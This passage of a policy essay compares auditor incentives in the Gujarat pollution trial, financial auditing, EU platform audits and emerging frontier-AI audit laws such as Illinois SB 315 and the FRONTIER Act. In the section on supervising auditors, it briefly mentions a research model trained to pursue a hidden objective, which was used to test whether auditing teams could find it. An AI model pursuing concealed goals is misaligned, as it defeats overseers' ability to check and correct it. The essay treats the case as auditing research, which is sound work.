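| Who checked the auditor | The pollution board, rarely | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
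| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To check how honest auditors were under the usual system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other factories. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

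Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit about 29% of the time under the usual system and about 5% of the time under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the change in incentives mattered more than differences in the firms' honesty or skill.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other factories. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because an honest report was likely to lead to penalties only for the worst polluters. The board threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in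 more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

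The trial also cannot show which part of the new system was responsible for the results, because every factory under that system got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks of the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, the business an auditor gained from a reputation for leniency could outweigh the risk of being caught by a re-check.

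Gujarat adopted only some of the package. From 2015 its software assigned auditors at random and factories paid a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had still not introduced independent on-site re-checks four years later. No official explained why, though 3ie, which funded the study, suspects a lack of staff and money or the influence of existing auditors. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, which had no pool of auditors to assign, considered the scheme but kept their old rules, under which factories certify their own compliance.

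### How far the trial carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The trial is most relevant to audits of narrow claims. If an auditor reports that changing the name on a résumé does not alter the score, a second auditor can repeat the test on the same version of the model. But two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a developer has done enough to stop its model from helping with a cyberattack, so a different answer from the second would not prove that the first was lenient.

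Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. If only three or four firms were able to examine a frontier developer, a regulator would soon have to assign each company an auditor it had already had, and the firms would know who their future clients were.

The Gujarat board also had considerable power. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the factories studied. An honest audit of a hiring tool would have less effect in New York, where the law does not require employers to fix the problems an auditor finds.

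Credit ratings are in one way a closer comparison, since a rating is also a judgement about an uncertain risk. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was larger where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment can influence judgements as well as measurements, although the research was not an experiment.

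### Enron and Wirecard

In financial auditing, a large, qualified firm with a reputation to protect can still fail. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the American energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It could have lost about $52 million a year by upsetting Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses from investors.

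Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. An auditor of an AI developer would make a similar mistake by accepting the developer's summary of its safety tests without looking at the original results.

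The United States responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Act made an independent committee of the board responsible for hiring them, restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients, and created a body to supervise auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not agree.

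### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest recent test of compulsory audits in technology. It requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties, such as handling complaints, explaining its advertising and assessing risks to the public. The platform chooses the auditor, but it cannot make the fee depend on the result or keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. It also cannot choose an auditor that has sold it related non-audit services in the previous year.

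Platforms published the first reports in November 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The reports typically found that a platform had met most of its duties but failed to meet some. So the auditors were willing to criticise the platforms that had chosen and paid them, at least on specific points.

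The overall verdict is hard to use because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion "negative". A platform with one faulty contact form can get the same verdict as one with serious failings, and readers have to go through hundreds of pages to tell them apart.

Critics have focused more on what the auditors examined. The law sets few measurable standards, and auditors relied heavily on benchmarks the platforms supplied. It was easier for them to confirm that a platform had a procedure for assessing risks to children than to judge the quality of the assessment. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on compliance with duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so their audits left out many of the most disputed questions.

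The auditors' independence is open to doubt too. EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, which the rules allow. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021 that auditors could become dependent on a small number of very large clients.

It is not yet clear that the audits lead to enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation behind the fine in December 2023, almost a year before X published its first audit. The reports may have prompted less public changes, since a platform must respond within a month to any failings by saying what it will do or explaining why it will do nothing.

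### What Illinois will require

Illinois has the first American state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Levi and colleagues and the Springfield Business Journal date the signing to 6 July 2026, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July.

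The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to write and follow a safety framework both start on 1 January 2028. The first auditors may therefore have only a short record of compliance to examine. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the audit requirement applies to it. The law sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

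The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but cannot make the payment depend on the result. Neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. An auditor can stay for any number of years, and nothing explicitly bans it from selling the developer other services. Andersen's arrangement with Enron might have been acceptable under these rules, unless a court read "financial interest" broadly.

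Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main duties, which include writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and may recommend improvements, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would keep the public safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor does verify the developer's conduct independently, but the developer still sets much of the standard by writing the framework.

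The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe and justify each type of redaction, but it decides first what to withhold, even from the attorney general, who might sue it.

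A critical audit report does not trigger a penalty by itself. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations such as failing to have an audit or failing to follow the company's own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues think an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would also cost about $1 million. A developer that fears an embarrassing report might therefore prefer to skip the first audit and risk the penalty, if it is willing to accept the publicity.

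### External evaluators under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers choose the evaluators, who test the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards in addition to the developer's own tests. This is narrower than a full audit because the evaluators do not have to examine how the developer makes decisions.

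A developer can go without outside evaluators if the new model is similar in safety to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make it easier to qualify by offering evaluators poor terms.

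The developer includes the evaluators' reports in its report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. The code is voluntary, and Meta has refused to sign it, but the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but only when a developer's information is insufficient or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Because the developer does not choose the evaluator, this power is the closest thing in current AI law to Gujarat's assigned auditors.

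### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft circulated in June 2026, includes a section on independent verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more developed text sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, followed on 22 July. Both are proposals, so developers have no duties under either.

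The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, and its wording is very close to that of the Illinois law. The penalty would be much heavier than in Illinois, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The Act is unclear about who would see the full report, because one clause gives officials a redacted copy and another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department the unredacted text of anything it redacts.

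The second check applies to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. This body would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. It would work as follows:

1. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
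2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
3. The verifier gives its opinion of that plan within seven days.
4. The developer sends the department the main findings and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of receiving the report, and publishes a redacted version of the report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

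Simultaneous reporting is an improvement because the developer cannot negotiate softer wording before the government sees the report. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings, which would work like Gujarat's re-checks. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had not fixed it.

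The developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed bodies, so a lenient verifier could attract more clients. The bill requires verifiers to show they are independent of the AI industry, but leaves the detailed rules on funding to the Commerce Department. The standard for safeguards is also very open. They are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a private company would in effect make a judgement that many people would expect an elected government to make.

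### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 had no dates until 3 December. That day the companies met the administration's AI task force, whose chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan lists what they agreed:

| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff watching how safe its models are | December 2026 |
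| An outside auditor under contract | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| A meeting at which a committee of independent directors reviews compliance | January 2027 |

Oddly, companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that an auditor would presumably check. The last commitment resembles the American rule on financial audits adopted after Enron, but the companies promise only to "aim" to hold the meeting. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

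Anthropic has gone furthest in naming outside examiners. METR staff already work in Anthropic's offices, and the company has announced a partnership with Accenture on embedded evaluation. The accord's commitment does not define an external auditor, so it is unclear whether METR or Accenture would count as one.

The company chooses the examiner under every rule and proposal in the table. The only exception is the Commission's separate power to appoint experts.

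| Rule | Who pays | What they examine | Who sees the report | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Compliance with the Act's duties | The Commission, a national regulator and, with redactions, the public | The platform must respond; the Commission can fine it |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Officials and the public, with redactions | Nothing automatic; fines for violations |
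| EU code | Not specified; usually the developer | A model's systemic risks | The AI Office; perhaps a public summary | The AI Office can investigate and fine under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (proposed) | The developer | Compliance with its own framework | The public, with redactions; unclear for officials | Daily fines for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Left to later rules | Whether safeguards are adequate | The developer and government; the public, with redactions | A plan to fix the problem; possible suspension of the model |
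| White House accord | The company | Model safety, undefined | Not specified | No penalty |

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The Gujarat trial points to two changes. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

Illinois already has much of what a common fund would need. From 2027, each large frontier developer must pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and legislators could add audit costs to that charge. But a common fund does little by itself. If developers still choose their auditors, auditors have a reason to please them. A fixed fee also rewards auditors for doing as little as possible, which is why Gujarat needed re-checks and bonuses as well.

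Having a regulator assign auditors goes further, but developers can reasonably object that they would have to give a firm they did not choose access to their most valuable secrets, and that the firm might work for a competitor the following month. A government could also use its choice of auditor to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Drawing auditors at random from an approved list would reduce this political danger, and developers could have the right to reject an auditor with a documented conflict of interest. That right needs a limit, because a company that could keep rejecting auditors would in effect choose its own.

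Charities can also pay for audits. METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits. It still depends on the companies because it needs their permission to see their models. METR has admitted that good relations with developers affected its judgement, which suggests that access can influence an auditor much as money does. A legal right of access would therefore help even an auditor that charges nothing.

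### Supervising the auditors

Someone also has to check the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal, registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The figure still shows that two decades of supervision have not made auditors reliable, but without inspections investors would not know about the problem. A similar body for AI would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and it would compete for them with auditors and developers.

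Re-checking some of an auditor's tests can be cheaper than inspecting whole firms. If an auditor invents five results and a second auditor repeats a random 20% of the tests in the report, there is a 67% chance that at least one invented result will be re-checked (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). With ten invented results, the chance rises to 89%. Re-checks can expose false results, but they don't show what the first auditor failed to examine.

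Another way to test auditors is to plant a fault and see whether they find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This would be difficult in a factory but is quite practical with AI. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not. A regulator could use such exercises to license auditors or set their fees, although skill at finding planted faults may not carry over to faults that nobody designed.

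Accreditation is the most familiar remedy, but probably the weakest on its own. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets out what a body must know and do to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation. National accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from the American firm Schellman. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so it cannot confirm that a hiring model treats women fairly. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, where every auditor had a certificate.

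A legislature could also make auditors liable for harm they should have helped to prevent. Investors can sue accountants in some circumstances, which gives an accounting firm a reason to resist pressure from a client. But a catastrophe under the Illinois law can mean a billion dollars of damage, a thousand times the fee for a million-dollar audit. Few specialist firms could get insurance for that, and a non-profit might stop auditing.

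At the other extreme, the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. This would encourage firms to enter the market, but it would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main check on a careless verifier. Capping liability at perhaps five or ten times the audit fee seems a better compromise. Auditors could insure against that amount, and paying it would still cost them more than losing a client.

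### The shortage of qualified auditors

All of these remedies assume that there are enough auditors, but legislators are not sure there are. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for a client. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The EU code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator reflects the same worry.

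If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need only 36 people in total. But those people must be able to understand unpublished work by a developer's best researchers, and the developers can offer them far higher pay. All six companies have also promised to hire an auditor by the same date.

Strict rules on independence make the shortage worse. The people who know most about training frontier models have usually worked for a developer, and many own its shares. A rule that excludes them all would leave auditors who are independent but cannot tell when a developer's answer is wrong. An audit firm could instead require its staff to sell their shares and wait a year or two before examining a former employer, as regulators often require of their own staff. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment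 to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. An accounting firm could then examine records and decision-making while a smaller organisation tested the models.

Audits of hiring tools do not need such rare skills, since calculating an impact ratio takes ordinary statistics. They are also more like Gujarat's pollution audits because there are many employers, several audit firms and a result that someone else can recalculate from the same data. A city or state could first try assigned auditors, fixed fees and random re-checks on these audits, then compare the new impact ratios with those found by auditors that employers had chosen.
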